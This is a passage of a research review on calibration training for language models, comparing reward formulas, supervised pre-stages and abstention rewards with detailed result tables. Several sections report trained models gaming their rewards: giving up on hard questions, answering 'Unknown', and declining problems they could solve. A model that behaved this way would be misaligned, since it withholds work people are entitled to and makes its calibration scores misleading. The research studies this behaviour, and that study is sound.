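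Lee and Lee correctly conclude that a flatter distribution cannot explain all of the gain, but on mathematics it could explain most of it, because the shuffled confidences were already better than RLCR's. The changes in average AUROC are consistent with this. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.60 on mathematics and stayed at 0.54 on unfamiliar tasks. For Qwen3-8B, it rose more, from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar tasks, so the stronger model seems to have become somewhat better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

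### What the remaining error looks like

In Lee and Lee's study, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLCR answered 66% of new Big-Math problems correctly. The table compares its results with those of a hypothetical forecaster that always states a confidence of 0.66.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, always 0.66 | Brier, RLCR | Brier, always 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
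| Big-Math | 66% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| MATH-500 | 57% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| AMC 2023 | 55% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| AIME 2024 | 7% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The match is close on every set. The model appears to have learned its success rate on the training problems and stated a confidence near that rate everywhere, even on a competition where it solved two of 30 problems. Scoring theory predicts this behavior for a model that cannot tell hard problems from easy ones.

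A stronger starting model's confidence tracked problem difficulty better, but still only partly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, applied RLCR to a Qwen 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They made 32 attempts at each AIME problem and four at each of the others. The model was overconfident in every confidence bin, so its average confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE.

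| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 0.065 | 95% |
| AMC | 76.4% | 0.111 | 88% |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8% | 0.205 | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | 47.3% | 0.243 | 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 0.321 | 68% |

Accuracy fell by 53 points from the easiest set to the hardest, while the model's confidence fell by 27, about half as much as it should have.

These experiments show that the reward is one cause of overconfidence. In comparisons by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee that kept the starting model, training problems and algorithm fixed, adding a calibration reward reduced ECE on almost every hard set, often by half or more. The clearest exception was AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, where the Llama model's ECE rose from 0.25 under RLVR to 0.41 under RLCR as its accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. The test with and without written analysis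 shows that the reward caused most of the gain, at least on HotpotQA.

The remaining error differs between models. On AIME 2024, the Llama model trained with RLCR had an AUROC of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.58. It ranked its answers almost perfectly but stated far too much confidence in all of them, so simply lowering its confidence scores would have removed much of the error. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar ECE but an AUROC of 0.54, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the same correction would not have changed that.

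Poor calibration results can come from a failure to learn as well as from a lack of ability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on RLCR and related work, and derives the same reward by averaging over confidence thresholds. Wu and colleagues first tried the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues directly with Qwen3-4B, but the model hardly responded to the threshold in its prompt and declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. They attribute this to noise in training, and got better results when the model stated a confidence instead.

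The two RLCR experiments on Qwen2.5-7B also gave different results. Damani and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.73 on Big-Math, while Lee and Lee obtained 0.59 with the same reward formula. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem and Lee and Lee sampled eight, and the teams also used different numbers of problems. Whatever the reason for the difference, Qwen2.5-7B can separate right answers from wrong ones better than it did in Lee and Lee's run, where its confidence was nearly constant.

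## Training experiments that compare reward formulas

Models trained with RLCR still overstated their confidence on hard questions. Another formula might reduce that error, but according to scoring theory, some formulas reward a model for failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested both possibilities by training small models under 13 reward formulas.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four sets of questions. Because computing power was limited, they trained Qwen 3 4B on only two of these sets and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model, on one. Each model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 100. The training algorithms were variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. In most tests, the models answered each question 16 times.

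Tan and colleagues defined easy, medium and hard questions differently in each dataset:

- They modified HotpotQA in much the same way as Damani and colleagues. Easy questions kept both useful passages, medium questions kept one, and hard questions kept neither, so the model had to rely on memory.
- They split Big-Math into thirds by how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem.
- They split DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, into thirds by GPT-4o's rating of each problem.

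None of these labels depends on the trained model's own answers, so bad luck on a question cannot make it count as hard.

### Giving up on hard questions

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on easy, medium and hard questions after training.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA | Big-Math | DeepMath-103K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 63 / 43 / 21% | 95 / 75 / 32% | 53 / 39 / 42% |
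| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63 / 42 / 20% | 95 / 75 / 31% | 51 / 38 / 40% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61 / 40 / 19% | 95 / 75 / 32% | 33 / 23 / 29% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 53 / 23 / 10% | 95 / 75 / 32% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20 / 6 / 2% | 94 / 70 / 27% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 63 / 42 / 21% | 95 / 74 / 31% | 53 / 41 / 43% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

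On the modified HotpotQA, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones when trained with the doubled Brier penalty. With log loss, it lost 68%, 85% and 90%. The relative loss grows with difficulty because, on most hard questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is below the threshold where giving up earns a higher reward (0.5 for the doubled Brier penalty and about 0.65 for log loss). On many easy questions, that chance is between 0.5 and 0.65, which probably explains why the model lost so many more correct answers on them with log loss.

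Tan and colleagues picked out three questions from the last training step under the doubled penalty, each with eight sample answers. The model answered the first question every time, with a confidence of 60 or 70. On the second, it guessed twice and wrote "Unknown" or something similar six times, with a confidence of 0. On the third, it gave up all eight times.

Differences in starting accuracy may explain why the same two formulas had very different effects on the two mathematics sets. Under both formulas, a right answer earns less than a wrong one when the stated confidence is below a threshold of about 0.25. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved less than 20% of the DeepMath-103K problems at every difficulty level. Once it learned to state confidences that low, the formulas rewarded it more for wrong answers than for right ones, an incentive to stop solving problems. On Big-Math,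 it started at 45% on the easy third and could climb well above both formulas' thresholds. This explanation fits the figures, but no experiment varied starting accuracy alone.

Qwen 3 4B started higher on DeepMath-103K, at 33%, and did not collapse. It reached 69% under the doubled Brier penalty and 79% under log loss. A faulty formula may therefore cause no visible harm if the model learns to solve the problems before it learns to give up.

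Reward hacking also improves scores on the usual measures of calibration. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen 2.5 had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.98 under log loss, compared with 0.14 and 0.78 under RLCR's formula. But the log-loss model answered only 2% of these questions correctly. It was well calibrated because it stopped trying to solve them and correctly predicted that its answers would be wrong.

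### Giving up without a reward for it

For Qwen 3 and Gemma, Tan and colleagues also used another language model to judge whether each response was an attempt or an abstention. Abstentions counted as wrong answers in training. The table covers the hard HotpotQA questions.

| Reward | Qwen 3: accuracy | Qwen 3: abstentions | Gemma 4: accuracy | Gemma 4: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 27% | 9% | 42% |
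| Correctness only (RLVR) | 21% | 6% | 17% | 0.3% |
| RLCR | 19% | 25% | 21% | 3% |
| Overconfidence-1 | 19% | 22% | 18% | 39% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 14% | 53% | 7% | 67% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 11% | 66% | 18% | 9% |

After RLCR training, Qwen 3 still gave up on a quarter of the hard questions, almost as often as before, even though RLCR's formula never gives a higher reward for giving up. Ordinary RLVR largely eliminated this behavior. The likely reason is that RLCR rewards small improvements on hard questions much less than RLVR does, so the model had little incentive to stop giving up.

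Gemma's results follow the theory less closely. Log loss has the higher threshold for giving up, but only the doubled Brier penalty produced obvious hacking. Overconfidence-1 and RLCR have similar incentives, but Gemma's abstention rate was 39% with the first and 3% with the second. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this. One Gemma run collapsed to zero accuracy, but this did not happen again when Tan and colleagues repeated it with the same settings.

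Abstentions also affect AUROC, since each one counts as a wrong answer and usually carries low confidence. On these hard questions, Gemma's AUROC was 0.72 under RLCR and 0.80 under Overconfidence-1. The higher score may not mean that the Overconfidence-1 model is better at recognising its errors, because it made far more errors that were trivial to recognise.

### Calibration by difficulty under sound rewards

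The Big-Math results show most clearly how calibration changes with difficulty, because accuracy varies widely and the hackable formulas are easy to exclude. The next table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 3B on easy, medium and hard problems. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Reward | Overconfidence gap (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | +4 / +24 / +66 | 0.04 / 0.24 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 |
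| Overconfidence-1000 | −6 / +11 / +49 | 0.07 / 0.11 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Overconfidence-1 | −16 / −4 / +24 | 0.16 / 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.68 / 0.69 |
| RLCR | −9 / −3 / +19 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.68 / 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −12 / −11 / +11 | 0.12 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Brier-log hybrid | −10 / −5 / +17 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.76 / 0.73 |

Every reward left the model overconfident on hard problems. Under RLCR, its ECE over the whole test set was only 0.02, but it was underconfident on easy problems and overconfident by 19 points on hard ones. Its average confidence fell 36 points between easy and hard problems, from 86% to 50%, while its accuracy fell 64 points. Under RLVR, confidence fell by less than one point, so the calibration reward did make confidence respond to difficulty, but only a little more than half as much as it should have.

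The underconfident formulas helped on hard problems mainly by lowering confidence in general. Compared with RLCR, Underconfidence-4 cut the gap on hard problems from 19 points to 11, but it increased underconfidence on medium problems from 3 points to 11. Both had an AUROC of 0.71 on hard problems. The hybrid ranked answers slightly better at every level but still had a 17-point gap on hard problems.

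The results for RLCR's formula on the other datasets depend on how much accuracy varies between the difficulty levels.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, modified HotpotQA | 63 / 42 / 20% | 0 / +4 / +14 | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B, modified HotpotQA | 66 / 40 / 19% | +12 / +14 / +19 | 0.64 / 0.72 / 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, modified HotpotQA | 65 / 40 / 21% | −18 / −6 / +6 | 0.58 / 0.66 / 0.72 |
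| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepMath-103K | 51 / 38 / 40% | −8 / +2 / −1 | 0.71 / 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 4B, DeepMath-103K | 76 / 71 / 66% | +6 / +6 / +7 | 0.74 / 0.62 / 0.62 |

On the modified HotpotQA, all three models became more overconfident, or less underconfident, as questions got harder. On DeepMath-103K, the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly grew. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings did not match Qwen 2.5's abilities well, since Qwen 2.5 solved slightly more of the "hard" problems than of the medium ones. Its average confidence could therefore be about right at both levels even if the model could not judge difficulty. Qwen 2.5's AUROC still fell from 0.71 on the easy third to 0.61 on the hard third, so a small gap on the hard problems did not mean that the model could tell which ones it had solved.

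Tan and colleagues conclude that underconfident formulas tend to produce less confident models. The trend is clear between RLVR and RLCR but much weaker beyond RLCR. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen 3 had a gap of 24 points under the hybrid, 19 under RLCR and 18 under Overconfidence-1, the reverse of the predicted order.

Qwen 2.5 was also less accurate under the hybrid than under RLVR, answering 26% of all DeepMath-103K problems correctly compared with 42%. Some loss is unsurprising, because the hybrid gives very little incentive to solve problems with a low success probability. Tan and colleagues suggest another mechanism: early in training, the underconfident formulas favour low-confidence answers, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from. Longer training might have narrowed the difference.

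Formatting failures make Qwen 3's results on DeepMath-103K a poor basis for comparing rewards. Under RLVR, Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1, more than half of its responses broke the required format, and these three runs had the lowest accuracies among the rewards that included a correctness term. RLVR scored 45%, against 79% for log loss. Tan and colleagues think the model may have run out of space before finishing its output. This test also used only two answers per question.

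Some training runs went wrong even though the reward was sound. In a first attempt on the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5's average confidence settled near 10 out of 100 under three rewards, including RLCR's, and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one example, the model's written analysis expressed certainty, but its stated confidence was 10. It was probably using a scale of 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when Tan and colleagues repeated the runs, and they used the new runs in their results.

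### Rewards for declining to answer

A developer may want a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, even though a model that writes "Unknown" to get a better Brier score is exploiting a fault in the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) makes declining an explicit option. Its method, reinforced hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

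Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model almost never declined to answer and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline everything.

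With a penalty of 10, the model came close to the same outcome but recovered. At about step 80 it was declining 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it had returned to declining about 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the harder ones. Declining everything is the best policy for a model whose success probability is below the threshold on every puzzle, so a severe penalty can discourage attempts before the model has learned to solve anything.

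If a model declines harder puzzles more often, that is only weak evidence that it can predict when it will fail. Harder puzzles have more characters and more complex statements, so the model could learn to decline based on those features alone. A stricter test compares which problems the model declines with how likely it is to solve each one.

### Whether models decline the right problems

Wu and colleagues define such a test, which has two parts. At a threshold t, the model should be right on at least a fraction t of the problems it answers, and it should have been able to solve less than a fraction t of the problems it declines. A model that declines more often can pass the first part and fail the second.

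Mohamadi and colleagues' results on MATH, a set of competition problems, allow a rough version of this test. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and gave it 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems from the two hardest levels. The last column estimates how many declined attempts would have failed, by comparing each model with the one trained without a penalty. This estimate assumes that the penalty did not otherwise change the model's ability and that formatting failures were negligible.

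| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined attempts that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | About 84% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | About 25% |

If the models had declined at random, about 11% of the declined attempts would have been failures. The actual share was higher for both models. The model trained with a penalty of 1 eliminated almost half the errors while losing one percentage point of correct answers.

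With a penalty of 10, by contrast, the model declined about three problems that it could have solved for every one that it would have failed. Declining was still the better choice under this reward, because the model would have been right on about 75% of these problems, which is below the threshold of 0.91. Answering them would have earned an average of 0.75 − 10 × 0.25, or −1.75. The model passes the test of Wu and colleagues even though it could have solved most of the problems it declined.

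The results on the logic puzzles are further evidence of selectivity. The model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of them when asked once. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again after each "I don't know", it solved 92.5%, well above the roughly 84% solved by the model trained without a penalty. It could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had first declined. It seems to have declined because a particular attempt was going badly, and repeated attempts let it find a better line of reasoning.

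Mohamadi and colleagues also compared reinforced hesitation with an RLCR-style model that declined whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but reinforced hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized, especially at high penalties. This may be partly because RLCR averages over thresholds and gives little weight to the high ones, where a severe penalty applies. A model trained for one penalty can focus on deciding whether to answer at that penalty.

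The drawback of that specialisation is that each penalty needs its own model. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to follow a penalty stated in the prompt, it responded in the right direction but weakly. Wu and colleagues had a similar failure when they put thresholds in the prompt. In their alternative, the model always writes an answer and a confidence, and a rule withholds the answer if the confidence is below the user's threshold. Because the model still writes the answers that are withheld, researchers can check whether they were wrong.

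Wu and colleagues measure how selectively a model refuses questions by the ratio of right to wrong answers among those it still gives. They average the numbers of right and wrong answers over all confidence thresholds, then take the logarithm of the ratio's improvement over answering everything. Random refusals would leave the ratio unchanged and score zero. On BeyondAIME, a difficult mathematics benchmark, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The small model's stated confidence was therefore better at filtering out wrong answers, regardless of which model solved more problems.

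### A reward tied to measured ability

Instead of a fixed penalty, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, pay for a refusal according to the model's current success on the same problem. During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem. If a fraction β of them is correct, a refusal earns:

$$R_{\text{refusal}} = \lambda(\tau - \beta)$$

Here τ is a target accuracy that rises towards 1 during training, and λ sets the size of the reward. A refusal earns a positive reward when the model's accuracy is below the target and a negative reward when it is above. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The model loses 0.5 if it calls a solvable problem unsolvable, which is different from admitting that the problem is beyond its abilities.

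Refusing is the better choice only when its reward exceeds p, the average reward for an attempt. If λ = 1, τ is close to 1 and no other attempt is a refusal, this happens only when p is below about 0.5. Refusals also raise the reward for further refusals, because they count as failures when the group's accuracy is calculated. A model with p = 0.6 that refuses half the time has a β of only 0.3, so refusing earns 0.7, more than the 0.6 it would expect from an attempt, although attempting was the better choice before the refusals began. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it means that the reward could encourage a model to decline more problems than its ability justifies.

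Peng and colleagues compared their method with TruthRL, which uses a three-way reward like that of Mohamadi and colleagues. Qwen3-1.7B refused 18.6% of problems and had an accuracy of 39.0% under TruthRL, compared with 10.6% and 45.5% under their own reward. They conclude that TruthRL made the model refuse too much. In another comparison, the model refused more often with a rising target than with a fixed one (6.9% against 4.4%), which they interpret as less overconfidence.

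The lower accuracy under TruthRL is consistent with unnecessary refusals, but a refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model is overconfident. A model that refuses 7% of problems could be refusing the ones it is most likely to get wrong or ones it would usually solve. To tell which, researchers would need to make the model attempt each refused problem several times and compare its success rate with the threshold that the reward implies.

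## Training experiments that keep the reward and change how it is learned

A model trained with a calibration reward may stay overconfident because training never reaches the confidence that the reward favours. Researchers can test this by keeping the model and the reward fixed and changing something else, such as the starting point or how the algorithm scales rewards. If calibration then improves on the same problems, the error that disappeared was not caused by a limit on the model's capacity. But most of these changes also add information or alter the reward, so few of the experiments isolate the learning process completely.

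### Why rare confidence values are slow to learn

Before any calibration training, the models that Wang and colleagues sampled rarely gave a confidence below 0.5, even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model actually tries. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model has finished an answer and now chooses among K confidence values. It gives each value i a score $\eta_i$ and picks it with probability:

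$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\eta_j}}$$

Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating value i, and let J be the average reward, $\sum_j \pi_j u_j$. Raising $\eta_i$ increases $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and reduces every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. Adding up these effects gives:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i u_i - \pi_i\sum_{j}\pi_j u_j = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

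The term in brackets is the advantage of value i over the average. The factor $\pi_i$ makes the update proportional to the probability that the model states that value, so even a much better confidence value gets almost no update if the model rarely states it. When one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute values of the derivatives sum to at most 2ε.

The delay compounds over training. Suppose a model chooses between confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 on a problem with p = 0.2. Under this formula, a model that starts by stating 0.2 in 2% of its attempts needs about nine times as many small updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. A model that starts at 0.2% needs almost 80 times as many. The formula therefore predicts that learning is slow but not completely blocked, though the runs in this study lasted only 160 steps. It also treats each answer separately, whereas a network shares its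 weights across problems, so low confidence learned on one problem can spread to others.

The training runs fit the prediction. When trained with RLCR or either of two other calibration methods, Qwen3-8B gave on average fewer than 5.3 different confidence values in eight attempts at a question. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, and AUROC fell from just over 0.7 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models had lowered their average confidence without getting better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

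The RLCR model's confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on MinervaMath, a harder set, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points, which left it overconfident on MinervaMath by 23 points.

### The supervised stage in CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example outputs. To make the examples, Qwen3-8B attempted each of 36,915 mathematics problems 50 times, and a program marked the answers. Each attempt then received a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers on that problem, $\hat{p}$, and the attempt's own result, z:

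$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z$$

If the model solved a problem in 10 of its 50 attempts, the correct attempts get a confidence target of 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.1. The average target is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the success rate. Under any proper scoring rule, the model therefore still does best by stating 0.2 if it cannot distinguish its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. If it can, it learns to state higher confidence in the correct ones.

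The researchers replaced the confidence in each attempt with its target. The model had solved many problems every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. So that the model would practise the whole range, the researchers used 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The proof about proper scoring assumes the model's natural mix of answers, which these balanced examples no longer match. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from those with right answers, so it did not practise faulty solutions.

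RLCR training then proceeded as usual. On the mathematics tests, the final model used one of its three most common confidence values in 21% of its answers, compared with 68% after RLCR alone.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
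| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The figures are averages over eight mathematics sets and eight sets of other questions. CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the four other calibration methods in the study. Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR comparison with three random seeds, and the gains were much larger than the differences between runs.

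### CalibSFT results by difficulty

The next table orders seven mathematics sets from easiest to hardest for the RLCR model.

| Question set | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, CalibSFT then RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MATH-500 | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| OlympiadBench | 63.2% | 63.3% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.5% | 64.2% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
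| MinervaMath | 51.8% | 51.9% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| AIME 2026 | 47.8% | 52.6% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 48.0% | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The MinervaMath results are the best evidence that the learning process caused part of the calibration error. Accuracy barely changed, but ECE fell by almost half and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.73, so the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The AIME results are harder to interpret because accuracy rose by almost 5 points on each set. In an overconfident model, that alone would lower ECE by about 0.05, roughly half of the improvement. AUROC on AIME 2024 and AIME 2026 was already about 0.94 under RLCR and fell slightly.

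Confidence also tracked difficulty better. Across the eight mathematics sets, the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Gemma 4 E2B shows the same pattern across sets of varying difficulty.

| Question set | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.177 | 0.078 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
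| MinervaMath | 0.303 | 0.127 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA (unfamiliar) | 0.264 | 0.130 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| NQOpen (unfamiliar) | 0.383 | 0.228 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Under RLCR alone, Gemma's ECE was 0.225 higher on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Starting training with CalibSFT reduced the difference to 0.074, so most of the extra error on the harder set depended on how training began.

More calibration error remained on unfamiliar factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% to 25% of NQOpen, PopQA and WebQuestions correctly, with or without CalibSFT. CalibSFT reduced ECE from 0.48–0.56 to 0.31–0.36 but changed AUROC by less than 0.02 on each set. The model's stated confidence was lower overall but hardly any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On LiveBench's reasoning tasks, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.08, but accuracy also rose from 32% to 42%, which could account for about half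 of the drop in ECE.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model could use on AIME 2026. Changing this budget makes the same problem harder or easier for the model. CalibSFT gave a lower ECE than RLCR alone at every budget, with similar accuracy. At 10,000 tokens, ECE was 0.11 with CalibSFT and 0.23 with RLCR alone.

### What else the supervised stage changes

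CalibSFT makes low confidences common, but it also gives the model an estimate of each problem's difficulty from 50 attempts, whereas RLCR scores each attempt only by its own result. The improvement could come from this extra information rather than from wider exploration.

A smaller experiment suggests that the information in the training targets matters. Wang and colleagues made confidence targets from ten attempts per problem and tested the models before any reinforcement learning. Targets based only on whether each attempt was right gave an AUROC of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.32 on mathematics, little different from the untrained model. Targets based only on the success rate gave 0.73 and 0.20, and an equal mixture of the two gave 0.80 and 0.18. But right-or-wrong targets are all 0 or 1, so the comparison also changes how many different confidence values the model is trained on.

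Without the balancing step, the model had a slightly higher AUROC after the supervised stage (0.82 against 0.80), although it effectively used about three confidence values instead of 30. The researchers did not compare the two versions after reinforcement learning. Training both further with RLCR would show whether the variety of confidence values produces the later gains.

Sampling 50 attempts per problem also added about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 needed for 200 steps of RLCR, so a fairer baseline would give RLCR the same additional computing. The ten-attempt version took about 32 GPU-hours and was almost as well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

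The RLCR runs also used dynamic sampling, which hinders calibration on hard problems because it discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Each remaining group of eight contains at least one right answer, so its success rate is at least 12.5%. On a problem with p = 0.05, about two-thirds of the groups contain no right answer and are discarded, and the average success rate in the rest is about 15%. A model that cannot tell which of its attempts are right would maximize its reward by stating a confidence of 0.15, three times the true rate.

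CalibSFT may partly correct this distortion, because its examples include problems the model never solved, with a target confidence of 0. The distortion follows from the filter's arithmetic, but Wang and colleagues did not measure its size. Even if it matters, it is a fault in the learning process and not a limit of the model.

Qwen3-8B was able to learn more accurate confidence than RLCR had taught it, because the extra information came from the model's own graded answers and the network stayed the same size. The experiment does not show whether the supervised stage taught the model to judge difficulty or helped it state what it could already judge. Probes of its internal activations could investigate this.

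### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together makes the two goals interfere with each other. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), trains for each separately.

They first trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for correctness alone. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence error, the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This rise is probably for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the generated text, because the same two numbers appear in their results for that measure. For verbalized confidence, overconfidence error fell from 0.426 to 0.363, while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%.

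The argument for interference concerns a single question. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to an answer. The model's accuracy, a, is the average of R, and its mean confidence, c, is the average of φ. Ma and colleagues assume that c is greater than a, and that right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive. If ℓ is the penalty for miscalibration, the overlap between the update that raises accuracy and the update that improves calibration is:

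$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\varphi) < 0$$

A negative overlap means the updates point in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and states a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. If the confidence stated with each answer stays fixed, the model can lower its average confidence only by giving more wrong answers.

The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, but an overconfident model can also close the gap by getting more answers right. With a squared penalty, (c − a)², including this effect changes the overlap to:

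$$2(c-a)\,\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\varphi)\bigr]$$

The covariance equals Var(R) multiplied by the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference cannot exceed 1, so for an overconfident model the overlap is never negative and the conflict disappears.

The theorem also does not describe RLCR, which compares each confidence with that answer's own result. In the example, RLCR gives a right answer a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one −0.49. The difference is 1.48, compared with 1 under RLVR, so RLCR gives this overconfident model a stronger incentive to be right. The incentive weakens only after the model learns to state low confidence on hard problems.

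DCPO may still help in practice. The model writes its reasoning and answer and then its confidence. The usual correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens. A second reward updates only the confidence tokens:

$$r_{\text{conf}} = -\,\bigl|\,q - \bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}z\bigr)\bigr|$$

Here β is the share of right answers in the group. The target has the same form as CalibSFT's, but the absolute error makes the reward improper. With β = 0.2, the target is 0.1 for the 80% of answers that are wrong and 0.6 for the 20% that are right. A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones gets the highest reward by stating 0.1, half its true success rate. DCPO therefore differs from RLCR both in its reward and in how it applies the reward, and part of any reduction in overconfidence on hard problems could come from this bias.

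The table compares three training methods on Qwen3-8B. The last three tests are programming benchmarks.

| Test | Accuracy: GRPO / RLCR / DCPO | ECE: GRPO / RLCR / DCPO | AUROC: GRPO / RLCR / DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0 / 90.2 / 90.2% | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 / 32.8 / 41.6% | 0.52 / 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.82 / 0.91 |
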